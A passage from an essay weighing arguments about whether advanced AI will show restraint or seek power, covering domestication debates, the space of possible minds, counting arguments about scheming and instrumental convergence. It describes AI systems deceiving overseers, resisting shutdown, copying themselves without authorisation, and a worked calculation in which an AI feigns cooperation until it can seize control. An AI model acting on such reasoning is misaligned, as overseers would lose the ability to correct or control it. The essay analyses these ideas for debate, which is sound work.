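Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for work on neural networks, thought the argument came down to whether people could handle the gap between what they want and what they specify. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk. By the end, LeCun had agreed that objectives must stay open to revision because nobody can predict all the consequences of fixed incentives. LeCun thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally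 building a powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could modify. Finally, Bengio worried that more capable agents exploit the gap more easily and do more damage, which leaves less time to react.

Apart from the orangutan example, the optimists in this thread hardly ever reasoned from the restraint of living creatures to the restraint of machines. LeCun compared machines to children and citizens, but to illustrate how one party can shape another's objectives. He expected machines to be easier to shape than people because engineers can edit a machine's objectives directly. He also said that essentially no AI system was yet autonomous, which was reasonable in 2019 but is no longer true.

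Pinker has his own version of the argument from design. His advice on a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is "Don't build one." He also calls the fear of a literal-minded machine self-refuting, because it assumes humans brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but misunderstands what people meant.

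The point about testing is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much a test can reveal. The point about blunders is weaker, because Pinker himself distinguishes intelligence from motivation. If the two are separate, an AI could know what people meant and not care, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich reach a hopeful conclusion without assuming that anyone can write down a good objective. They were answering Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape AI. If Hendrycks is right, the argument from missing drives fails, because it depends on the premise that natural selection won't shape AI.

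Hendrycks relied on Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the differences. AI systems meet all three, since companies build many versions, keep the successful ones and base later models on them. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expected selfish AIs.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing, which made dogs meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, but draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection in the wild. In their view, domestication depends on who controls reproduction. By that standard house cats are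 only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are wholly domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and copying itself.

The counter-charge doesn't apply to this argument, which assumes that selection tends to produce whatever the selector rewards, as it did with Muir's hens. It doesn't assume that an AI is like a person, or even like a dog. Still, Boudry and Friederich caution that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe. Some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness, and an army could select AIs for lethality while controlling their reproduction completely.

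Their answer to the problem of deception is less satisfactory. An AI that understood how its makers were selecting might hide its selfishness to survive. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide selfishness only if it were already selfish, so this cannot explain how selection made it selfish. That is a good reply to Hendrycks, who says selection is the source of the selfishness. But an AI could also have reason to deceive its makers simply because it has a long-range goal that they would remove if they knew about it. Boudry and Friederich don't address that possibility, since they set instrumental convergence aside at the start.

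Boudry and Friederich also consider commercial pressure, which could lead companies to select for something other than docility. Their counterexamples are aviation and nuclear power, competitive industries that became safer. Airline passengers care about safety, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has far more uses and so can fail in more ways, but they see no reason this should favor selfishness in particular.

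*Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in April 2026. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. They write that even very simple replicators in ecosystems reliably evolve cheating, parasitism and manipulation.

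Boudry agrees with most of this. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he describes natural selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in biology. He thinks pessimists neglect it in favor of instrumental convergence, which he considers much shakier. He disputes only how close the ecosystem scenario is.

But Müller and his co-authors also doubt that breeding AI would be safe. Animal breeders selected for traits such as milk or wool that didn't affect whether people could control the animal. AI developers select for intelligence. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, this makes a system more able to deceive people and escape their control. Imperfect control makes matters worse because it selects most strongly for whatever evades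 it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

This objection to the comparison with dogs is stronger than the counter-charge. A breeder who had to select for cunning in every generation might still get friendly dogs, but would have less reason to trust a dog that seemed friendly.

Boudry replied in PNAS that AI was still domesticated and that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how near the danger was. In *Reply to Boudry*, published in July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behavior, or "phenotype", and that such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They don't attribute this to evolution, but they think it could make an ecosystem scenario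 possible.

Boudry answered on his blog that breeders had always worked from outward behavior, and had bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but it doesn't address the point about rare failures. A dog that a breeder has misjudged may bite a few people, whereas a company may run very many copies of a model it has misjudged.

Boudry also denies that today's language models deceive anyone in the full sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings does deceive predators in this sense, because the genes for the pattern spread when the trick works. A deployed language model gains no such benefit from misleading a user, so Boudry sees only the appearance of deception, just as he sees only the appearance of love in a chatbot that professes it. This is a sensible warning against inferring a selfish motive from a false statement. It is less reassuring about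 control, because an AI's false reports can mislead its overseers whether or not the AI benefits. Boudry concedes that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, and Müller and his co-authors want reproduction to stay under human control. But they have no agreed way to tell when humans no longer control a system's reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026) make this complaint in another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They propose that regulators assess whether the whole system around a model, and not just the model, has acquired the ingredients of evolution.

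### Can a projected belief be true?

Where the counter-charge applies, it shows only that an optimistic prediction is not evidence, though people who make it sometimes imply more. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that advanced AI will be deferential by default, then moves to 50% because a distinguished engineer confidently predicts that it will be. The listener later learns that the engineer was picturing a loyal assistant and would have made the same prediction whatever the truth was. The prediction is therefore no evidence either way, and the listener should go back to 30%. Going lower would require evidence that people who project tend to get the answer backwards, or an independent argument that AI will be defiant.

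The counter-charge does not affect sceptics who never relied on the engineer. The economist Bryan Caplan, a critic of Yudkowsky, is one example. When Yudkowsky asked him which parts of the case for worry he denied, Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

Optimists make the corresponding mistake when they treat the origins of pessimism as a refutation. Pinker traces warnings about technology back through the Romantics to Prometheus, Pandora and Faust, but that history doesn't show that the warnings are false. People also told stories about plagues long before anyone understood infection, and the plagues were real. Boudry's complaint about the word "goal" is a substantive objection if he is right about current software, whether or not AI experts arrived at their view through projection.

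Pessimists can also put too much weight on agreement among themselves. Müller and colleagues find it alarming that they and Hendrycks, who come from different fields, have converged on an "intuition" about the danger. Such agreement is evidence only to the extent that they would not all have made the same mistake. If everyone who thinks about powerful minds tends to imagine conquerors, several experts imagining one is little more evidence than a single expert doing so.

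Zador suspected something like this in the 2019 thread. He compared Russell's killer robot to someone who, when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, answers 642 and −638, which is correct but unnatural. He thought the robot example came to mind because humans, with their "warped perspective", default to killing. He may well have been right about why the example has a button that kills. Russell put it there, and someone listing a machine's options can leave out the peaceful ones as easily as the group selectionists left out cannibalism.

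But even with Zador's forcefield, which removes the killing from the example, nobody can switch the robot off. If we likewise remove the human advisers from LeCun's comparison, we have no reason left to expect deference unless engineers have already built it in.

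## What does the size of the space of possible minds prove?

Pessimists also argue that restraint is improbable without relying on details about any particular machine. They point out that human minds occupy a very small part of the *space of possible minds*, meaning the set of all ways to build a mind. If a machine's mind could lie almost anywhere in that space, it seems unlikely to be close to ours. But this argument ignores how people actually build machines, so it can establish only a little about them, and some pessimists have concluded far too much from it.

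### From Sloman's map to the "tiny dot"

The phrase "space of possible minds" comes from Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who also worked in computer science. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), he treated people, animals and AI programs alike as "behaving systems". He thought there were many smaller divisions rather than "one major boundary between things with and without minds" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2022). In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan lists what the space contains: the minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build. These accounts describe how minds can differ, but not how likely a given mind is to exist.

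In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Yudkowsky drew all of humanity as a "tiny little dot" inside a much larger sphere of possible minds. He argued that forecasters who ask what AIs will do wrongly assume that AIs form a natural class, as humans do. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which share a molecular machine called ATP synthase. He compared having a word for "AI" to having a word for everything that isn't a duck.

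There are about 2 to the power of a trillion minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or less. A claim that all of them do something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does it has that many chances to be true. Yudkowsky therefore told readers to resist saying either that all minds do something or that none do. By this rule, nobody should say that every capable mind is kind or that every capable mind seeks power.

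The enormous number of possible minds matters less than it seems to, because a claim about all of them can still be true if something makes it true in every case. For example, every one of those minds would fit on a trillion-bit disk. Also, optimists and pessimists mostly disagree about what is probable, and claims about all minds or some mind don't settle that. In 2016, Yudkowsky agreed with Caplan that "possibility" means nothing and only probabilities matter.

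Bostrom describes human minds as a "small and fairly tight cluster" in the space of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, but only because we have learned to judge differences by comparing humans. Anyone who saw their brains side by side might be unable to tell which was whose. Bostrom uses this comparison to loosen the reader's intuitions. He gives three ways we might predict what a superintelligence will want, and none relies on the size of the space. We might know because competent designers gave it a certain goal, because it inherited the motives of a copied human brain, or because many different goals would give it the same instrumental reasons.

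Bostrom also notes that although the orthogonality thesis implies that odd combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, any particular combination may still be hard to build. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* similarly says that the thesis is about which designs are logically possible and implies nothing about which ones researchers would want to build.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, was less careful. Its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which dates from 2013 and may not reflect its current view, describes human minds as "a tiny dot in the vast space of all possible mind designs" and infers that very different minds are unlikely to share the complex motives of humans and other mammals. The next paragraph claims that a superintelligence would tend to commandeer the resources that human life depends on, whatever its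 goals. This second claim depends on instrumental convergence, not on the size of the dot, which is no evidence of what the minds outside it are like. But the FAQ introduces instrumental convergence only afterwards, so a reader could easily think that the second claim follows from the first.

### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the dot has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human traits such as kindness and the urge to dominate have specific causes, mainly in the lives of our ancestors.
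2. Most possible designs for a mind lack those causes.
3. So most possible designs lack those traits.

*Mind design space*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, gives the reasoning behind the first premise. We can safely assume that a human stranger feels anger and sadness, can see and hear, and speaks a language. But people have these traits because of particular pressures on their ancestors, so we can't expect them in a random alien or AI.

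The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the same trait can have more than one cause. Yudkowsky's essay happens to contain an example. Freely rotating wheels, like the one in ATP synthase, have evolved on three known occasions, and people also put wheels on carts without natural selection. A machine might likewise come to spare or exploit others for reasons that have nothing to do with human ancestry.

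The argument is much easier to defend if it covers only the human forms of these traits, with the emotions and habits that produce them in people. But then it leaves open how a machine would behave. A machine without human kindness or ambition might still leave everyone alone, or it might still take over the world.

### One hundred designs

Suppose there are 100 designs for a capable mind. One has human restraint, one has human aggression, and 98 have neither. Somebody picks one at random, with each equally likely. For simplicity, assume the restrained design is safe and the aggressive one is dangerous.

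Ninety-nine of the designs lack human aggression, 99 lack human restraint, and 98 lack both. An optimist can cite the first fact and a pessimist the second, but neither has yet explained what those 98 designs do.

If all 98 carry out harmless instructions and then stop, the chance of picking a dangerous design is 1%. If all 98 pursue goals that would lead them to take whatever they could get, the chance is 99%. If they are evenly divided, it is 50%. Human restraint and human aggression are equally rare in all three cases, so we can't infer from their rarity which case we are in.

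Readers can easily mistake "equally rare" for "even odds". The New Atlantis' *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, an essay critical of Yudkowsky and his allies, describes them as believing that robots are "just as likely to be benevolent as malevolent". In the example, the two human traits are equally likely, but each has only a 1% chance, and the outcome depends on everything else.

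In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict a new kind of entity that is probably indifferent to people and might kill them as a side effect of pursuing its own ends. They may be right, but indifference alone isn't dangerous, since a pebble is indifferent to people too. Their argument for danger also needs instrumental convergence.

### What does "most minds" mean?

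The example assumes a finite list of designs with equal chances, but the real space of minds comes with neither. In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as software and argues that there are infinitely many. Proportions in an infinite collection depend on how it is ordered. For example, half of the whole numbers are odd when we list them in the usual order, but if we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, two-thirds of each group of three are odd, even though every number still appears exactly once. "Most minds" therefore has no meaning until somebody chooses a *measure*, a rule that assigns a weight to each design or group of designs.

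Choosing a measure isn't as simple as treating everything equally. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, an online essay from May 2026, illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. Then draw a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three reasonable answers:

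- If we pick the two ends of the chord at random, the probability is 1/3. Turn the triangle so that one end is at a corner. The chord is longer only if the other end falls on the third of the circle between the other two corners.
- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, the probability is 1/2, because the point must lie in the half of the radius nearer the centre.
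- If we pick a random point inside the circle to be the middle of the chord, the probability is 1/4, because the point must lie within a smaller circle that has a quarter of the area.

Each method treats its options as equally likely, and the methods disagree because their options are different. The same thing can happen with the 100 designs. If we instead group them into three kinds (restrained, aggressive and neither) and give each kind an equal chance, the probability of human restraint rises from 1% to 33%, although the designs are the same.

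Developers select among the versions they train rather than drawing designs at random. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges compares arguments from the size of the space to a common creationist argument. A creationist counts the possible sequences of amino acids in a protein, notes that very few work, and concludes that nature could not have found a working one by chance. The count may be right, but natural selection is not a random search.

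*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives a similar example. Of all the DNA that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs, yet intelligent animals with legs are common. This is a good answer to anyone who argues that a kind of mind is unlikely to be built just because it is rare among possible minds. But it gives no reason for optimism. Legs are common because they helped the animals that had them, and the paper acknowledges that we don't know how hard it would be to make training produce "don't kill us" as reliably as evolution produced legs.

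One commenter objected that the choice of measure hardly matters, because friendly goals will be rare on almost any measure unless somebody builds a lot of specific information into it to favor them. The author replied that this was just a counting argument about counting arguments. That reply seems too quick, since a goal that protects everything people care about does have to be fairly specific. But training supplies an enormous amount of specific information, and the question is whether it is the right information.

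The commenter didn't really deny this. Using invented numbers, the commenter put the chance that a random superintelligent neural network would be friendly at about 1 in 10<sup>9999</sup>, but raised it to roughly 20% for a network built from a pretrained model, and to perhaps 50% after further training. Nearly all of the final estimate comes from how people made the system. (Whether training on human text deserves that much credit is a separate question.)

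### Belrose and Pope's parody

The most prominent attack on this kind of reasoning is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), by the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. It responds to an argument about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. The argument, which Carlsmith set out in a report, is that almost any long-range goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas an AI that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore "more" schemers, and training will probably produce one, other things being equal. Carlsmith himself favored only a looser version, that the possibility deserves substantial weight because there are many ways to end up with a schemer.

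Belrose and Pope replied with a parody of the counting argument. Suppose a neural network is trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A lookup table that gets all 992 examples right could give any of those sums for each remaining pair, and only one is correct. Almost every table that fits the examples is therefore useless on new pairs. By the same logic, the network should memorize its examples and fail on new pairs, but networks trained on this task learn to add.

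Networks can fail to generalize. Belrose and Pope cite Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Such networks are often close to the good ones, but ordinary training avoids them.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave the best reply in the comments on the essay. He argued that the parody counts *functions*, or complete tables of answers, when it should count the *programs* that could produce them. Addition has only one correct table, but a huge number of programs produce it, since anyone can add useless comments to a short program.

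An invented case shows how much difference this makes. Suppose every program is 100 bits long. A program that adds correctly uses 20 bits, and the other 80 can be anything, so there are 2<sup>80</sup> such programs. A program that memorizes the examples uses 60 bits to store them, and the other 40 determine its answers to everything else, so there are 2<sup>40</sup> of those. The programs that add outnumber the ones that memorize by about a trillion to one. Someone counting programs would correctly predict that networks learn to add, so the parody does not discredit every counting argument.

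Steven Byrnes, a pessimistic AI safety researcher, developed the point in another comment. Counting programs this way favors simple ones, because a simple program leaves more bits free. But a specification that ends with "the goal is" and leaves the rest to chance is shorter than one that ends with "the goal is helpfulness". The corrected count could therefore still favor an AI with some arbitrary goal.

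Another reader asked what the counting added if simplicity supplied the weights. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 60%. The reader also cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a program learned to play a video game. The coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand edge, so the program learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the practice rounds fixed this, although countless other wrong lessons still fitted what the program had seen. The experiment shows that training can teach the wrong goal and that a little more evidence can correct it, but the number of possible wrong goals doesn't explain either result.

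Belrose and Pope illustrate another difficulty with counting goals, using an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies and also at small black dots, which in its pond are usually flies. If nothing about the frog settles whether it wants flies, dots or both, there is no definite number of goals to count.

Belrose and Pope are right that we can't infer how likely outcomes are from how many are possible, but Hubinger is right that their parody doesn't refute a counting argument that chooses better what to count. He also says he has no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely in neural networks. Such an argument would require knowing which programs real training favors.

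Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but can't justify a number that low. Among other reasons, they argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behavior drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. This may or may not hold for very capable systems, but it is at least evidence about how training works.

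### Byrnes and the random mind

In a February 2026 dialogue, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever this benefited it, and would not care who lived or died. A fictional optimist objects that this is "a very specific and strange thing to expect". Byrnes agrees that nearly all random things are not ruthless sociopaths, since most of them are more like clods of dirt.

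The optimist meant a random *mind*, and Byrnes asks how anyone would pick one, given that "Minds don't just appear out of nowhere." The optimist suggests looking at the minds we have actually seen, humans and language models, almost none of which are ruthless sociopaths. This is another choice of measure, which gives all the weight to minds that already exist. That is reasonable if future systems will work in the same way. Byrnes remarks that a frogfish isn't much like a human just because both are animals, and he expects future systems to work differently from the minds we have seen.

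The optimist insists that Byrnes needs a positive reason for his view and can't simply declare it the default. Byrnes accepts this too and starts to give one. He argues that a machine able to found companies or invent new sciences could not be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the ones that work. It might search for actions that achieve its goals, or it might imitate people. He thinks only the search leads to ruthlessness by default.

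Whether or not that argument succeeds, we can use the clods of dirt to improve the example of the 100 designs. Suppose 90 of the 98 turn out to be incapable of anything impressive. We can ignore those 90 if we are asking about a highly capable AI. Ten designs remain, and between one and nine of them are dangerous, depending on the eight left from the 98. Restricting attention to capable minds changes the proportions a great deal, but we still need to know how the remaining designs work.

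Byrnes wrote both parts of the dialogue, so the optimist's arguments are only as strong as Byrnes made them, and a commenter complained that Byrnes hadn't answered smarter versions of the optimist's position. The concession is still significant because it comes from a pessimist who thinks even a 50% chance of human survival is far too optimistic. He doesn't claim that we should expect ruthlessness from a mind we know nothing about.

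By itself, then, the size of the space supports suspending judgement about whether an AI will have human restraint or human aggression, which is different from giving each a probability of 50%. The commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* asked whether, knowing nothing, we should put even odds on a superintelligence spending its time building anime cat-girls. The author said no, because we shouldn't assign even odds when we know so little about the process that produces a mind. That outcome is very unlikely because developers have little reason to train an AI to build cat-girls, but we know this from facts about developers, not from the size of the space of possible minds.

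## Is aggression easier to derive than restraint?

Suppose we know nothing about what an AI wants. It might dislike power or enjoy it for its own sake, and we have no reason to think either more likely. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that these possibilities roughly cancel out. But power also helps with most other things the AI might want, so the AI may still be more likely to seek power than to avoid it.

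Pessimists deny that expecting aggression from an AI is as much a human projection as expecting restraint, mainly because they think aggression is easier to derive. A machine without the human urge to dominate could still have a reason to take what people have, since it would be useful for many different goals. But unless the machine had something like human kindness, it would have a reason to spare people for their own sake only if its goal specifically included them.

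### From a goal to a grab

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and try to acquire resources. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, condensed the argument for self-protection into a chess example. A machine that is switched off can't play chess, so a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew understands this and explains it to friends, though adults at his lectures have objected angrily. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's site Self-Aware Systems, a chess robot would also benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, and it might copy itself so that losing one copy mattered less.

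Bostrom (2012) generalized this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. In a Noema interview, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, he added that the paperclip maximizer would do better without humans, because they might switch it off and their bodies contain a lot of atoms that it could use to make paperclips.

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

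1. An AI has a final goal that reaches some way into the future, and it chooses actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. For almost any such goal, the AI does better if it keeps running and has more resources.
3. People hold resources the AI could use, and they might switch it off.
4. The AI can take those resources, or keep itself switched on, for less than it would gain.
5. Its goal gives little or no weight to what people would lose.
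6. So the AI takes the resources and protects itself.

None of these premises involves rivals, mates or pride. If we changed the fifth so that the AI's goal gave great weight to people, the AI might spare them, but only because we had added that concern. The AI's taking follows from the original premises without any such addition.

Still, "almost any" in the second premise is a claim about the proportion of possible minds or goals, and such a claim needs a measure. The fourth premise is easy to overlook, but a lot depends on it.

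In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a mathematical model of this argument, which the philosopher David Thorstad describes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Their toy universe consists of regions filled with bits. The agent can burn a bit in one region to get a unit of energy, then use that energy to improve a bit in another. It gives each region a weight and tries to maximize the weighted number of good bits. It burns everything in a region with no weight, and it still strips a region with some weight whenever the gain elsewhere is larger than the loss. For example, if ruining the human region loses the agent 10 points but the energy gains it 11 elsewhere, the agent ruins the region.

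Thorstad finds this unsurprising. He remarks that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He also notes that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from human designers, who could give the human region a large weight. Resources would then flow towards people, which he says is "not obviously a bad thing".

But a large weight doesn't make the agent leave people alone. In the model, an agent that values the human region highly improves many of its bits and uses up the rest as resources to do so. This helps people only if they want the same bits that the agent does. So for an agent to show restraint, its goal has to give people enough weight and value something close to what they value, which may include being left alone.

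### Restraint as a policy

But an AI that cares about nobody can still have a reason for restraint. Taking things can be risky, so the fourth premise may be false.

Suppose an AI has a 0.5 chance of reaching its goal if it cooperates with people. If it tries to seize control and succeeds, its chance rises to 0.9. If people stop it, they will shut it down or restrict it, and its chance drops to 0.1. Let *q* be the probability that they stop it. Its chance of reaching the goal if it makes the attempt is

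0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q* = 0.9 − 0.8*q*

This is greater than 0.5 only if *q* is less than 0.5. For example, the AI should go ahead at *q* = 0.25, where the attempt gives it a 0.7 chance, but cooperate at *q* = 0.75, where the chance is only 0.3.

The calculation works equally well for paperclips, chess and digits of pi, so restraint can be derived from almost any goal in the same way that Omohundro and Bostrom derive taking resources. A planner favours whichever better serves its goal. To this extent aggression and restraint are symmetrical again, and the pessimist can't say that power-seeking follows from goals and planning alone.

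Optimists have used this argument. Zador's warning about retaliation against the coffee robot amounts to saying that *q* is high. In the same thread, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun observed that people have an instrumental reason not to steal, because the law punishes theft. He thought laws similarly restrain companies and governments, which are already superhuman in some ways, though he admitted that the laws occasionally fail.

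People can also change the other numbers. If cooperation gives the AI a 0.8 chance instead of 0.5, rebellion is worth trying only when *q* is below one eighth, so treating the AI well makes it less tempted to rebel. But if people merely put the AI back to work after a failed attempt, it has the same 0.5 chance as before, and rebellion is worth trying whenever it has any chance of success.

This kind of restraint lasts only as long as people or other machines can enforce it. Suppose *q* is 0.75 today, but the AI expects it to fall to 0.25 next year because people are handing over more and more of their infrastructure. If the AI loses little by waiting, its best plan is to cooperate for a year and then seize control. Until then it behaves exactly like an AI that is fond of people, and its good record may be why people hand over the infrastructure.

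Most optimists hope for something else. They want a machine that would leave people alone even if nobody could stop it. In the example, an AI would do that if it counted the harm to people as a loss of, say, 0.5. A certain success would then be worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to it, which is less than the 0.5 it gets by cooperating. That 0.5 has to come from the AI's goal, and the argument from planning can't supply it. (People often hold back when nobody could punish them either, but they have social instincts to help them.)

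Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion more mathematically. He finds that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Most agents would find such power attractive whatever their goals, unless they were already doing very well or stood to lose a lot by trying for it. In a world more like today's, where nobody can get absolute power and trying for it is dangerous, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for prediction. Two people could therefore agree about how an AI reasons but disagree about whether it would grab power, because one expects a single dominant AI and the other expects many rivals.

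### Gallow's random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what it will pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with his own ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would rather keep the time it would take, and he might fail anyway. To predict what an AI will do, we have to know what the attempt would require and what else the AI could do instead.

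Some people have told Gallow that costs will be lower for a superintelligence. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says this is assuming something about the AI's desires and should beware of projecting human ones. He is right about some costs. An AI that loves calculating pi might hate to pause its calculations, even to turn humanity into computer parts. But the risk of failure depends on what the AI can do and what others can do to stop it, so a more capable AI should fail less often, whatever it wants.

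Gallow then tests instrumental convergence directly. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assigns its desires at random. Each complete way the world might go gets a score for how much Sia wants it. Each score has the same average, is as likely to fall above it as below it by any given amount, and is independent of the others. He assumes Sia acts rationally on these desires.

In any one-off choice between two options, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer either. But Gallow does find three biases:

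- Sia somewhat favours options that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble over many outcomes is an average, so it is seldom very high or very low, while a certain outcome can be either. The certain outcome is therefore more often the best on the menu.
- In many situations, Sia is more likely to keep its desires than to change them, since a future self with other desires might choose something that the present Sia doesn't want.
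- Sia favours options that lead to more choices later.

He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. An AI whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources, because that would delay the milk.

The bias towards later choices can even favour risking death over staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so if Sia's desires are random, it is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

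Another of Gallow's examples is a reason not to take too much comfort from this. Each day Sia may take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and Sia's desires for them are random, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two prizes. But the first prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being its favorite, so Sia has a nine-in-ten chance of waiting on the first day. If waiting meant acquiring money or computers that opened up the later options, nine out of ten random agents would start by acquiring them. So random agents can be equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans and still be very likely to begin the same way.

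Gallow doesn't deny this. But a reader of an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, gave him a case in which an early action opened up more choices. He replied that such an action also leaves more to chance, so two of the biases he describes conflict, and that he had no idea which would be stronger.

The independence of Sia's desires is a more serious limitation. A paperclip maximizer wants paperclips whether it makes them on a Monday or a Tuesday. Having a goal in this sense means caring about one feature of the world and ignoring most of the rest. Sia has a separate, unrelated attitude to every complete history, so it may strongly desire one history and be strongly averse to another that differs only in a trivial detail. It is therefore not surprising that money has little general use for Sia. Gallow reasonably asks anyone who objects to his way of assigning desires to say which probabilities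 he should use instead.

Tarsney offers something weaker. His random agents care about final outcomes and not about their own actions. He assumes we have no reason to expect them to prefer one outcome to another, but he doesn't require their preferences to be independent. He measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to the possible outcomes. If one option lets an agent do everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will run at least a small risk to get it.

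Few real choices are like that, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. In a case like the one in his proof, an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can either rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one of them three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that hates a single outcome and is equally happy with the rest is certain to be satisfied if it takes the first option, but has only an 11/12 chance with the second. An agent that wants just one outcome has a 1/9 chance of getting it with the first option and a 1/4 chance with the second. We can't say which option gives an agent more useful power without knowing which kind of agent it is.

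Gallow concedes that the thesis of instrumental convergence has "some grains of truth", which may be a reason to worry, but he denies that they make catastrophe the default result. Tarsney defends these grains of truth but concedes that they may not predict much. He also says he has given no reason to think that the goals of real AIs will be anything close to random. The grain Gallow finds most plausible is that agents preserve their own goals, but Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require this.

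One of Gallow's results is less reassuring than it may look. He shows that if Sia has *n* options, it has at least a 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup> chance of choosing any given one. With four options, one of which is to disempower humanity, the chance that Sia chooses disempowerment is at least 12.5%. With twenty, the minimum is about two in a million. As with the 100 designs, the minimum depends on how we divide the options, so neither figure means much.

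### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) divides the pessimists' claim into three: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. Pessimists need the third claim, but he thinks their arguments mostly support the first.

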